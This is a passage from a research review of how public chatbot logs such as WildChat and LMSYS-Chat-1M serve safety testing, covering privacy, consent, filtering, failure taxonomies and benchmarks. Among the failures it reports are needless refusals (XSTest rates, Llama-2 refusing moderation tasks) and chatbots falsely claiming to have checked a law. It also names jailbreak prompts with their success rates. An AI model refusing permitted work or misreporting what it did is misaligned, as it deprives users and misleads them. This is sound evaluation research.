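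*sharetrawl* collects links from forums and code sites, and also from the records of services such as urlscan.io, which check web addresses for security threats. A link can end up in those records even if its owner sent it to only one person, so a "public" conversation may never have been posted publicly. For many conversations, sharetrawl also records where it found the link, which is sometimes the post in which the user shared it. Researchers must promise not to identify anyone, but in these cases the dataset leads them to the user's account.

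People who want their conversation removed from sharetrawl have to post its link on the dataset's discussion page, which draws attention to a conversation they want to hide. The maintainers then drop it at the next weekly update and erase the earlier versions of the dataset. Researchers must delete any conversation that the maintainers tell them has been removed.

### What the licences mean for publishing a test

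Ai2 first released WildChat under its own ImpACT licence, which restricted how the data could be used. It later switched to ODC-BY, an open data licence, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* lists WildChat-4.8M under the same licence. ODC-BY lets anyone copy, change and share the data, even commercially, if they credit the source. A tester can therefore publish the prefixes word for word, along with the new replies and the grades, so that others can check every step.

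ODC-BY covers the database as a whole but doesn't resolve privacy or copyright questions about individual messages, so the licence is no defence for a tester who reprints a conversation containing a real person's address.

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes with a much stricter agreement. People who download it may not share it, try to identify the people in it or infer sensitive facts about them. If they use a model's recorded replies, they must follow the terms of that model's developer. LMSYS can require them to delete some or all of the data at any time.

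A tester can follow these rules by publishing the conversation IDs, code and results without the text. Others can then download the collection under their own agreement and rebuild the test. The rule on recorded replies matters most for tests with several turns, because the prefix includes the first model's replies. A test that uses only opening messages avoids that problem. If LMSYS ordered deletions, the benchmark would shrink, and older scores would no longer be strictly comparable with new ones.

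A strict reading of the transfer ban might rule out sending the conversations to an AI company's model for a new reply. LMSYS can't have intended this, since Zheng and colleagues themselves suggest regenerating the answers with other models.

| Collection | How people gave permission | Main conditions for testers | What a tester can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, open version | An agreement, then a pop-up about publication | Credit the source | Conversations, new replies and grades |
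| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Acceptance of the site's terms | No passing on, no identifying people, deletion on request | Conversation IDs, code and results |
| ShareChat | None for research; they made a share link | Non-commercial use, credit, no identifying people | Conversations, for non-commercial use |
| sharetrawl | None for research; they made a share link | As ShareChat, plus approval by hand, no passing on and deletion on notice | Code and results |

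The licence for sharetrawl, one of the link collections, covers the compilation and its labels, but the conversations belong to whoever wrote them, and the chatbot companies' terms still apply. The ban on commercial use could also prevent a company from using the collection to test its own product.

### Personal details left in WildChat

WildChat's makers ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds and masks personal information, before they published the data. To find out what it had missed, Mireshghallah and colleagues sampled 5,000 English conversations, taking only one per IP address so that heavy users would not dominate. They dropped very short conversations and those with duplicate openings, then ran a commercial detector from Microsoft's Azure service over the text.

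GPT-4 also labelled each conversation by task and by sensitive topic, such as health, job applications or erotica. The researchers checked 20 conversations for each label and dropped the labels that were right less than 70% of the time. Average accuracy was 89% for tasks and 87% for the remaining topics.

More than 70% of the queries still contained what the detector classed as personal information. It appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, where people had often pasted in documents or files without removing it. Almost 15% of queries mentioned sensitive matters that such detectors don't look for, including sexual preferences and drug use.

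The 70% figure doesn't mean that 70% of users are identifiable. Most detections were names of people or organisations, and stories contain many invented names. The detector also mistook pieces of code for web addresses. But some of the rarer detections were serious. Nearly all the email and street addresses the researchers checked were correctly labelled, and many belonged to real people. One string labelled as a passport number was a real passport number. The strings labelled as bank account numbers were all mislabelled, but most were access keys for online services.

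Many of the personal details in these conversations concern people who never used the chatbot. One user pasted in a message that named the other party in a price negotiation, and another asked for help with a recommendation letter that gave a student's marks. WildChat's two consent steps don't cover these people.

Mireshghallah and colleagues reported the sensitive examples to WildChat's makers, who took steps to remove more of this material, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild*. The *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025) lists additional search rules, manual corrections and a scan for working passwords and keys. Current copies are probably cleaner than the one used for the 70% figure. But sensitive topics are harder to remove, because removing the topic from a conversation about someone's drug use would mean deleting the whole conversation.

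### Can someone identify the users?

In WildChat, all conversations from the same IP address carry the same scrambled code, so anyone can group them. The dataset card recommends combining the code with the browser details to link conversations from the same user. Linking conversations is useful for finding heavy users and scripts, but it also means that one conversation signed with a real name can reveal who wrote hundreds of others.

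In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI company could recognise a customer from the text of their prompts alone. In their scenario, the customer had switched to a relay service that hides who is asking.

They used WildChat-4.8M as a stand-in for the company's records. After removing duplicates and probable bots, they had 172,509 conversations from 25,357 users. They treated the most recent quarter of the conversations as anonymous and the earlier ones as the company's identified history. A Google model turned each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The simplest attack then assigned each anonymous conversation to the author of the most similar identified one, or to nobody if no match was close enough.

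The attack correctly matched at least one conversation for up to about 10% of the WildChat users with a known history. At that setting, it also wrongly matched up to 10% of the users without one. If the two groups were the same size, there would be roughly one false match for every correct one, so a match would suggest a link but not prove it. Rewriting the prompts to hide names and writing style made almost no difference.

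The same attack worked on 50 to 75% of users in SWE-Chat, a collection of sessions with coding agents. That result comes from only about 30 people, who may have been easy to match because programmers keep returning to the same project.

Pham and colleagues matched conversations with other conversations, which reveals a name only if the attacker already knows who wrote one of them. Chatbot companies know the names of many of their customers, so a company could in principle compare WildChat with its own records.

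In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used text and an AI agent with full internet access to identify users of the forum Hacker News and people interviewed with Anthropic's interviewing tool. They report high precision for work that would take a dedicated human investigator hours. Forum profiles and interviews probably reveal more about a person than a typical WildChat conversation does. In Pham and colleagues' sample, the median WildChat conversation contained 45 words from the user.

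*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) comes closer to ordinary chatbot use. The researchers gave masked ChatGPT logs to a web-searching agent, which correctly identified one person from hints about location, employer, research topic, publications and career dates. However, the logs came from the researchers' own group of at most 12 people, and academics have an unusually detailed public record.

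None of these three studies involved trying to identify WildChat's users, so the share who are identifiable is unknown. The risk is clearly higher than in 2023, when exposing a particular user would have meant searching by hand. An agent can now do much of that searching cheaply for thousands of users.

### Is opt-in consent enough?

*AI Fiction in the Wild* defends using WildChat for research on its users' stories, many of them erotic. It argues that these users explicitly agreed to publication, that WildChat's makers have reduced the risks enough, and that the public urgently needs to know how people use chatbots because companies disclose so little. The researchers accept that some risk remains and present their decision as a trade-off. They did not ask their university's ethics board for approval because the data was already public.

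Current industry practice strengthens their case. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of chatbot developers' privacy policies, found that all the developers it covered train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some don't. WildChat, by contrast, required visitors to consent. The comparison is limited because training on a conversation doesn't put its full text online.

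*AI Fiction in the Wild* also raises doubts about consent. Many visitors may not have read or understood the agreement, and even something posted publicly can hurt its author if the wrong people see it. The free chatbot was also an inducement to agree, especially in countries where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT. Someone who has no other way to use a tool is less free to refuse its conditions. People in some of these countries may also face worse consequences if their conversations are traced to them.

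Contributors also have trouble withdrawing their conversations. To have one deleted from WildChat, they must find it among millions of records, send the maintainer the conversation's identifying code, give a reason and, if possible, help to verify that they wrote it. If one of the filters flagged the conversation, it will only be in the restricted version, which they can't open without permission. Deletion doesn't affect copies that others have already made, and ODC-BY lets them keep sharing those. LMSYS can do more to honour a request because it forbids copying and can order deletions.

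*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a data-donation study, used much stronger protections. Crowdworkers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan uploaded their ChatGPT histories after software on their own devices had removed names and contact details. The researchers told the crowdworkers that they could withdraw and that their raw conversations would never be published. Even the de-identified text won't be released. This is far better for the contributors, but outside testers can't replay any of the conversations.

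The two-step consent seems good enough for tests that report only totals. If a tester sends WildChat prefixes to a new model and publishes a failure rate, the contributors are hardly more exposed than before. Reprinting conversations in a benchmark or a paper is harder to justify, because it draws new readers' attention to particular people, and neither the contributors nor the people they wrote about specifically agreed to that. Testers can reduce the harm by checking each conversation by hand before they print it and leaving out the address codes that link it to other conversations.

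### How redaction and filtering change a test

Masking names makes a conversation safer to publish but less natural. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many names appear as numbered placeholders such as NAME_1. If the tenant from the invented example had typed the landlord's name and address, the new model might have to draft a letter to a placeholder. It could ask for the missing name, invent one or treat the text as a template. It would have done none of these with the original message. The placeholders may also suggest to a model that it is reading a processed dataset and not talking to a user.

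Redaction weakens tests of privacy the most. Mireshghallah and colleagues found many jailbreak attempts in which people tried to get a real person's phone number or address from the chatbot. Once the name is removed, a new model has nobody to look up, so a safe reply is very little evidence that it protects privacy. WildChat marks every conversation in which its makers masked something, so a tester can calculate the failure rate with and without those conversations. If the two rates differ, redaction may be the cause, although conversations that contain names also differ in other ways.

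Filtering removes whole conversations. WildChat's larger collection originally had 4,804,190 conversations. In August 2025 its makers deleted every one that OpenAI's filter had flagged for sexual content involving minors, even from the restricted version. This removed 60,854 conversations, or 1.3% of the total, and left 4,743,336. There are obvious legal and ethical reasons not to distribute this material, but without it researchers can't use WildChat to check how a new model handles such requests.

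The next cut is much larger, leaving the open version with 3,199,860 conversations, about a third fewer than the restricted one. The open version excludes any conversation in which OpenAI's filter or Detoxify flagged a message, including the chatbot's. Yan and colleagues report that WildChat's makers counted a message as toxic when its Detoxify score was above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while sharetrawl uses 0.5. WildChat's lower threshold probably removes many harmless conversations along with the harmful ones, and a single flagged message removes even a long, otherwise ordinary chat.

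For some failures this changes the result completely. Suppose a new model gives dangerous help in 1% of the conversations that the filters removed and in 0.01% of the rest. In the restricted version, where 32.5% of conversations are flagged, the failure rate would be

0.325 × 1% + 0.675 × 0.01% = 0.33%.

In the open version it would be 0.01%, or 33 times lower. Reweighting can't correct this because the flagged conversations are missing. The two versions might give similar rates for failures that have little to do with toxic language, such as a false claim to have checked a law.

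Researchers who need the flagged conversations can apply for the restricted version, but they must explain in detail why they need it. The makers reject vague reasons such as "for research purposes". Anyone who wants to repeat a test that used the restricted version must also apply, so its results are harder to check than those from the open version.

sharetrawl's maintainers complain that public collections often remove harmful material and so hold back safety research. They cite the restricted version of WildChat as an example, which is a little unfair, since it keeps toxic conversations apart from those flagged for sexual content involving minors. sharetrawl screens out child sexual material too, but keeps most other harmful content. Its model judges flagged 14,998 conversations as harmful, among them 483 related to cyberattacks and 326 to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear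 weapons. Researchers can get this material without WildChat's filters, but it comes from people whom nobody asked.

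## Failures found by reading the recorded conversations

Researchers can look for failures without running any chatbot, by grading the replies already in the logs. The makers of the two large collections did this first, using automatic content filters. These filters catch offensive or dangerous language but miss wrong answers. Later studies have used language models as judges to find those.

### Flagged replies in 2023

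Zheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's filter over LMSYS-Chat-1M. They treated a flagged user message as an attempted jailbreak and a flagged reply as a successful one. The last column below shows the number of conversations with a flagged reply divided by the number with a flagged user message.

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
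| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 13,463 | 85% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 2,112 | 69% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 6,721 | 95% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 53 | 6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 94 | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 109 | 30% |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 | 18 | 23% |

Failure rates from logs are a poor way to compare models because they depend on both what users ask for and how the model responds. GPT-4 gave a flagged reply in 1.5% of its conversations and GPT-3.5-Turbo in 1.2%, but GPT-4's users sent flagged messages about twice as often, and GPT-4 was less likely to comply with them.

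The counts are probably also too low. Zheng and colleagues found many harmful messages that the filter had missed, and used some of them to test its next version. That version scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. The test was deliberately hard, since it consisted largely of messages the earlier version had missed.

In WildChat's conversations from April and May 2023, the chatbot's replies were toxic more often than the users' messages. The share of toxic replies fell sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's model update of 27 June. That is plausible, but WildChat's GPT-4 chatbot also went offline from July to October, so the mix of models, and perhaps of users, changed at about the same time. Sending the April and May prompts to the updated model would have distinguished between the two explanations.

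### Failures that no filter would catch

In the invented example, the chatbot falsely told the tenant that it had just looked up a law. A content filter would not flag that reply. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* searches for such failures in its 100,000 English WildChat conversations.

The same two researchers describe the two-stage labelling in a follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). First, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each flag signals in the conversation, such as a factual error or an expression of frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then uses the signals to label whether there was a failure and whether the user reacted to it. A failure is visible if the user corrected the chatbot, complained or repeated the request, and invisible otherwise.

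The study found a failure in 63% of the conversations using this method, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of noticing. It sorts these invisible failures into eight types. The table also gives the annotators' agreement (kappa), first when they worked from the signals and then when they had only the transcript.

| Type | What happens | Kappa, signals | Kappa, transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
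| Drift | The chatbot strays from the user's goal or adds things nobody asked for | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Confidence trap | It states something false with confidence and the user accepts it | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Mystery failure | The user's goal goes unmet and no other type explains why | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Silent mismatch | It answers a different question and neither side mentions it | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Death spiral | It keeps producing much the same output despite corrections | 0.80 | 0.68 |
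| Contradiction unravel | It contradicts itself without admitting the change | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution or a complaint | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Partial recovery | It corrects an error but only partly meets the goal | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Some of these don't quite fit the label "invisible", since a user who keeps correcting the chatbot has clearly noticed a problem. The study's "mixed" label covers conversations in which the user caught some failures and missed others.

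In an earlier version of the study, which used 168,563 conversations and Claude Sonnet as the only labeller, drift was the most common type, followed by the confidence trap and the mystery failure. Drift and the confidence trap were each more common than visible failures, which made up 22% of the total. The walkaway appeared in 5.9% of failed conversations. Drift's ranking is doubtful, though, because later agreement scores show that annotators often disagree about what counts as drift.

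The earlier version also found failures in only 18% of conversations, compared with 63% in the current version. Both versions sampled the same WildChat transcripts with much the same exclusions, so nearly all of the difference must come from the labelling. The earlier version counted a conversation only if the user's goal had gone unmet, and its researchers preferred missing a doubtful case to labelling it wrongly. The current version counts any failure anywhere in the conversation, so neither figure means much without its definition. The share of failures that were invisible barely changed, from 78% to 79%.

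The checks on the labels are fairly weak. For the earlier version, each researcher read 100 conversations alongside the model's analysis and judged the labels to be good, but people who see the model's answer first may be persuaded by it. When annotators in the later version had only the transcript, they disagreed in 22% of conversations about whether there was any failure.

### What a user's silence means

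The 79% figure may overstate how inattentive users were, because most of them never wrote a second message. In the earlier version's sample, 63.5% of conversations had a single turn. A user who saw that the reply was useless and closed the page would count as having noticed nothing. In conversations with more than one turn, the invisible share drops to 50%.

Even users who write again often don't make their dissatisfaction clear. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 English ChatGPT dialogues in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. They tested whether software could pick out the 17.8% of user messages that followed such a reply. On a measure where guessing scores 17.8%, the best method scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1, reading only the user's message, scored about 26%. One dissatisfied user who had asked for an Instagram bio typed only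 "SHORTER" in reply.

Feedback buttons are not a substitute for reading the conversations. *UXBench* (2026) found that likes and dislikes were extremely rare in 400,000 randomly sampled turns from an AI assistant.

Transcripts can also look fine when the user was unhappy. *MonitrLLM* (2026) asked people to rate their own conversations and add notes. The researchers found failures in 45 of 194 conversations, but in 11 of those they could see no fault in the transcript that explained the complaint. One person said the writing "still sounded very AI". A model judge that saw only the transcript would probably have passed these replies.

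Users also differ in how readily they object. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof sampled about 1,000 English conversations a month from WildChat-4.8M, from May 2023 to July 2025, and had a model rate each user's skill with AI. Their main analysis excluded the Midjourney and Zexy templates, which made up 22% of the sample. The least skilled users had failures in 24% of their conversations, and 86% of those failures were invisible. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, but only 22% of those failures were invisible.

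Part of this pattern comes from how the labels are defined. Questioning and refining the chatbot's output raises a user's skill rating, but pushback also counts as a sign that something went wrong under the failure labels. Skilled users also took on harder tasks. A product's logs could therefore show more failures only because its users had become better at spotting them.

### Complaints and corrections

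Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to study how users react to chatbot replies. They labelled every user message after the first as praising the reply, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with or without a correction, asking for clarification, or containing no feedback.

Feedback appeared in 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat and 43 of 74 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. From the fifth message on, nearly all messages contained feedback. Praise was rare. These shares are much higher than they would be for the full collections, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had selected them for containing feedback, and the WildChat conversations were unusually long, averaging more than six turns.

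Two annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback (kappa 0.70). GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it labelled as feedback contained none. Labelling every later message as feedback would have been right more often. Newer models may do better, but a count of complaints from an unchecked classifier shouldn't be trusted.

Refusals don't explain the complaints. Fewer than 3% of replies in either collection were refusals, and the share was about the same whether users had complained, praised the reply or done neither. Praise is an even worse guide to safety, since it often came from people attempting jailbreaks.

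A complaint doesn't always mean the reply was bad. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a model judge whether each piece of negative feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it judged that 47.9% would. A tester who counted every complaint as a failure could therefore count about twice as many general faults as there were.

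Liu and colleagues consider feedback too noisy to be dependable for training, since using it to rewrite replies gave mixed results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that these results are partly due to the model judges. They planted errors in good replies and had a smaller and a larger model repair them, with and without a user's hint. For the cases where only the version with the hint fixed the error, they asked a stronger model which reply was better. It chose the corrected reply in 81% of cases when the smaller model had written the replies, but only 55% when the larger one had.

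With feedback from real conversations, the judge chose the corrected reply in 54% and 34% of cases. Those figures are less certain, because the model that decided whether a complaint had been resolved often disagreed with a human checker. But the planted errors alone show that model judges miss faults a user could point out. If the judges in *Invisible failures* have the same weakness, some failures go unnoticed by both the judges and the users.

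### What the excluded conversations would add

The earlier version of *Invisible failures* gives the clearest account of what the exclusions removed. Of 261,792 English conversations, the researchers dropped 65,088 as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then another 28,141 that they describe as immediate refusals with nothing to analyse. The two exclusions removed 36% of the sample.

The refusals make up 14% of the conversations left after the first cut, which is puzzling because Liu and colleagues found refusals in fewer than 1% of WildChat replies. They were tagged "invalid input", so many may have been empty or garbled messages. If the chatbot wrongly refused some reasonable requests, the study missed those failures.

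The reported failure rate of 18% applies only to the conversations that were kept, which included 29,640 failures. The rate for the whole sample could be from 11%, if none of the excluded conversations contained a failure, to 47%, if all of them did.

The exclusions also remove most of the cases where a chatbot did something its developer had tried to prevent, so the failures that remain are mostly unhelpfulness and error. Zhao and colleagues counted how often well-known jailbreak prompts in WildChat led to a toxic reply. "Narotica" did so 62% of the time and "JailMommy" 71%, but "Do Anything Now", which more people had tried, did so only 16% of the time.

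Putting these conversations back wouldn't be enough, because the labels mostly record whether users got what they wanted. Someone who used "Narotica" and received an explicit story did get what they wanted. A safety tester would need a second set of labels for replies that the chatbot shouldn't have given, even if the user was pleased with them.

### Using the failure types in later tests

Reading the logs shows which failures occur without a tester provoking them, and in which settings. The earlier version of *Invisible failures* found that drift was unusually common in creative writing and interface design. It also found that visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where users can run the code and see that it doesn't work. Tests in other fields need a grader that checks the answer directly, since relying on users to object would miss most errors.

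The logs can't show how often a current model fails. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review 1,044 of the failures and assess whether they would persist in a more capable model. It judged that 94% definitely or probably would, and that 91% involved how the chatbot behaved in the exchange, not only a lack of ability. The most common problem, in 79% of cases, was that the chatbot answered when it should have asked what the user meant.

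That is a model's prediction about other models, and "probably" accounts for almost all of the 94%. The main diagnosis is also hard to apply. In the later version's checks, annotators agreed only 63% of the time on whether a chatbot had answered without clarifying (kappa 0.21). The test is a good idea, but it would need a much sharper definition, perhaps with prompts that leave out a specific fact the model needs.

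The logs also don't record what happens after a chat ends. WildChat wouldn't show whether the tenant sent the letter and the landlord's lawyer pointed out that the law had changed, or whether the tenant checked the citation first and avoided any harm. Researchers can therefore label a reply as false or dangerous, but they can't use the logs to count the people it hurt.

*OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) builds a benchmark from labelled failures. Its developers had GPT-5.4-nano read WildChat conversations and describe failures, such as dropping an instruction without saying so. They then tested whether search systems could find the conversations that matched a description. No particular words mark these failures, so a keyword search will miss most of them.

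*EduWild* (2026) goes further by using the failures it found to improve a product. It analysed 900 conversations between adult learners and chatbots that teachers had configured. The chatbots broke the teachers' rules about workflow and boundaries more often than they gave incorrect content, and a test of factual accuracy would have missed these violations. The researchers then built software around the chatbots to prevent the failures and tried it with 200 people. The average number of targeted failures per conversation fell by 65.2%, although the participants were playing students from a scenario card rather than doing their own coursework.

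## Safety tests built from selected prompts

Most failures in the recorded conversations come from old models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Vicuna, but testers can still give the same prompts to new models. Researchers have built several benchmarks from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M by keeping only the hard or harmful conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used WildChat prompts to test new models.

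### How to filter a million conversations

The fullest account of the filtering comes from Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, who reduced WildChat to 1,024 difficult tasks. They first removed:

- messages of fewer than 10 or more than 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one)
- conversations of more than five turns, which tend to drift between topics
- conversations in languages other than English
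- toxic conversations
- messages that closely resembled another message
- all but the last conversation from each device

GPT-4-Turbo and two Claude models then rated the difficulty of each remaining task on a five-point scale. The team dropped the tasks that all three models rated easy or very easy and randomly selected 1,500 of the rest, keeping the mix of task types close to WildChat's. Human reviewers then removed nonsensical tasks. A model grades each reply using a checklist for that task, with questions such as whether an essay has the 1,200 words the user asked for.

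WildBench measures ability, not safety, because its team removed toxic conversations. Developers of safety benchmarks follow similar steps, but they rank conversations by how harmful they are, usually with a content filter, and keep the most harmful ones.

Choosing hard prompts makes differences between models easier to see. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored prompts out of 10 for their value as test material, and Zheng and colleagues compared 50 that scored above 8 with 50 that scored below 2. The people who wrote the prompts voted for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5-Turbo on 52% of the high-scoring prompts but only 22% of the low-scoring ones.

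Rankings based on selected prompts can also be accurate. WildBench's ranking of the leading models has a correlation of up to 0.98 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. Safety benchmarks rarely have an outside measure like this to check against.

### The two LMSYS safety tests

Zheng and colleagues made one test for moderation tools, which check messages for harmful content. They picked 110 messages that OpenAI's filter had not flagged and labelled them by hand. About 20 messages fell into each of five categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and sexual content). Twenty-five of the messages were harmless, so a tool could not score well by flagging everything.

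On this test, GPT-4 scored 0.71 and the next version of OpenAI's filter scored 0.36. The gap probably exaggerates how much worse the filter is in general, since the new version is likely to miss some of the same kinds of content as its predecessor, a disadvantage GPT-4 didn't have. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.00, but only because it refused nearly all of the moderation tasks.

The other test gives every model the same 50 jailbreak conversations, drawn from ten models' logs. The table compares the share of replies that OpenAI's filter flagged in this test with the ratios from the original logs, where each model received only its own users' attempts.

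| Model | Flagged replies on the 50 shared conversations | Ratio in the model's own logs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 16% | 6% |
| Claude-2 | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 30% |
| Vicuna-13B | 66% | 85% |
| Alpaca-13B | 74% | 69% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo looked much weaker than GPT-4 in the logs, but the two did equally well on the same prompts. Some of the difference in the logs may therefore have come from the users. The main advantage of a fixed set of prompts is that it keeps differences between users out of the comparison.

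Fifty conversations are too few for fine comparisons, though. A result of 34% means 17 flagged replies, and given sampling error alone, the true rate could be from about 22% to 48%. Llama-2 and Claude-2 differ by one flagged reply. The filter is also a weak measure of safety. For example, a reply that explained how to commit fraud would probably count as safe because it fits none of the five categories.

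### ToxicChat, WildHallucinations and WildGuard

Other benchmarks use the same conversations for different purposes, and some contain much less real text than their names suggest.

ToxicChat consists almost entirely of messages from real users. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 opening messages that people had typed into LMSYS's Vicuna demo in March and April 2023. They drew the messages at random and labelled them afterwards, so the share of toxic messages, 7.10%, is a reasonable estimate for that site. To save work, they used an automatic tool to mark 4,668 messages as harmless. A trial suggested that this would miss about one toxic message in 48.

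ToxicChat tests moderation tools rather than chatbots. OpenAI's filter caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages, although 84.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic. The researchers also trained two small classifiers. The one trained on ToxicChat scored 72.1 on a combined measure of accuracy, while the one trained on six older datasets, mostly of text from outside chatbot conversations, scored 42.7. Toxic requests to a chatbot are apparently quite different from toxic posts on social media.

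*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) kept only the names that came up in WildChat, about 7,900 people, companies, places, programs and other things. It used the same prompt to ask models for a paragraph about each one, then checked the answers against web pages. The benchmark therefore measures whether models know about the things users mention, not how they answer users' actual questions. It includes obscure subjects that a test based on an encyclopedia would miss, since 52% of the names had no Wikipedia page among their sources.

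The models' ranking depended on the scoring rule. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of correct statements, 93.4%, but declined to answer for more than a quarter of the names. When the researchers required every statement in an answer to be correct and counted declining as a failure, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 scored highest.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a moderation tool trained on mostly synthetic data. Only 1,888 of the 86,759 training examples, about 2%, are prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Language models wrote most of the others, basing some on real conversations. The test set comes only from the synthetic part of the data, so a high score on it doesn't show how well a tool handles real users' messages. The harm labels on the 1,888 real prompts came from OpenAI's filter, so some of the prompts labelled harmless are probably toxic.

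Rao and colleagues point out that refusals need their own label, because grading only for harm doesn't separate needless refusals from helpful answers. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a program), both kinds of reply are harmless. Searching for typical refusal phrases works only moderately well, scoring 71.0 out of 100 on a set of such replies, compared with 98.1 for GPT-4.

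### WildChat prompts in system cards

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card or model card that reports its safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both used WildChat in these tests in 2024, but they measured different things.

Anthropic used prompts from WildChat to measure how often its models refuse. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, its model card from March 2024, explains that a good model should refuse most of WildChat's toxic prompts and few of the others. That card gives the results only as a chart, but the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, published that June, gives the numbers in a table that also includes XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

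| Model | Toxic WildChat prompts refused | Non-toxic WildChat prompts refused | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.4% | 11.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.0% | 11.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 93.6% | 8.8% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 90.0% | 6.6% | 33.1% |

The last two columns are both meant to measure needless refusals, but they rank the models in nearly opposite orders. Claude 3 Haiku refused the fewest non-toxic WildChat prompts but a third of the XSTest prompts. XSTest concentrates on harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones, whereas WildChat's non-toxic prompts cover a much wider range of requests. Some of the WildChat refusals may also have been justified, because users can ask for things that pass a toxicity filter but that the developer doesn't allow, such as a copy of a copyrighted text.

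For its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) selected the 200 WildChat conversations in each category of its content filter whose last user message scored highest. An automatic grader then checked whether each new reply broke OpenAI's policy. GPT-4o's replies complied 94.5% of the time and o1's 98%. A model can comply without refusing, by answering part of the request or offering help, so GPT-4o's 94.5% isn't comparable with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.4% refusal rate.

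Selecting the highest-scoring messages probably made the test too easy. A filter gives its highest scores to the most blatant messages, which are also the easiest for a model to recognise. On a harder set that OpenAI wrote itself, GPT-4o gave acceptable replies only 71.3% of the time, compared with 92% for o1. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported 98% on the WildChat test for both o1 and GPT-4.5, which left little room to tell better models apart. OpenAI's later card for o3 and o4-mini does not list the test among its evaluations.

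OpenAI has since moved to prompts from its own traffic. In the GPT-5 system card, it called its standard test of disallowed content "relatively saturated" and planned to publish only a harder set in future, the Production Benchmarks, which it had introduced earlier with ChatGPT agent. In an addendum on sensitive conversations, OpenAI explained that it had built these tests around cases its models handled badly, and warned that the error rates don't reflect average traffic. The system card's description of the conversations as "representative of production data" is therefore easy to misread.

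By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting evidence from both challenging and representative prompts. The contents of its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) list a section on each, and the GPT-5.5 card, from April, kept both sections.

The GPT-5.5 card also shows how one misjudged kind of request can change the overall score on a small set of selected prompts and mislead the set's makers. On the challenging prompts about hate, the share of acceptable replies fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing hateful content. Its policies allow these translations, but the grader had counted them as failures.

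The change also makes the results harder to check, because outsiders can't use OpenAI's private prompts. By contrast, anyone with access to WildChat's restricted version can find the 200 highest-scoring conversations in each category and run them on another company's model.

### Do selected prompts predict what happens in real use?

Williams and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which come from real ChatGPT conversations where earlier models had failed. They compared the results with those from replaying a random sample of ChatGPT conversations on each new model. Both sets came from private traffic, so the comparison doesn't directly show how well prompts selected from WildChat would work.

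The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content and three successive upgrades, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes 27 cases. In 13 of them, the failure rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The random sample predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the selected prompts in 7. These are the six that the selected prompts got wrong:

| Upgrade and type of failure | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Random sample, per 100,000 replies | Selected prompts |
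|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to 5.1, extremism | 0.1 to 2.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0% to 0% |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2, extremism | 2.0 to 0.8 | 1.9 to 1.3 | 0% to 0% |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4, extremism | 0.8 to 4.6 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0% to 0% |
| GPT-5 to 5.1, violent wrongdoing | 35.2 to 19.7 | 26.1 to 14.3 | 1.8% to 4.1% |
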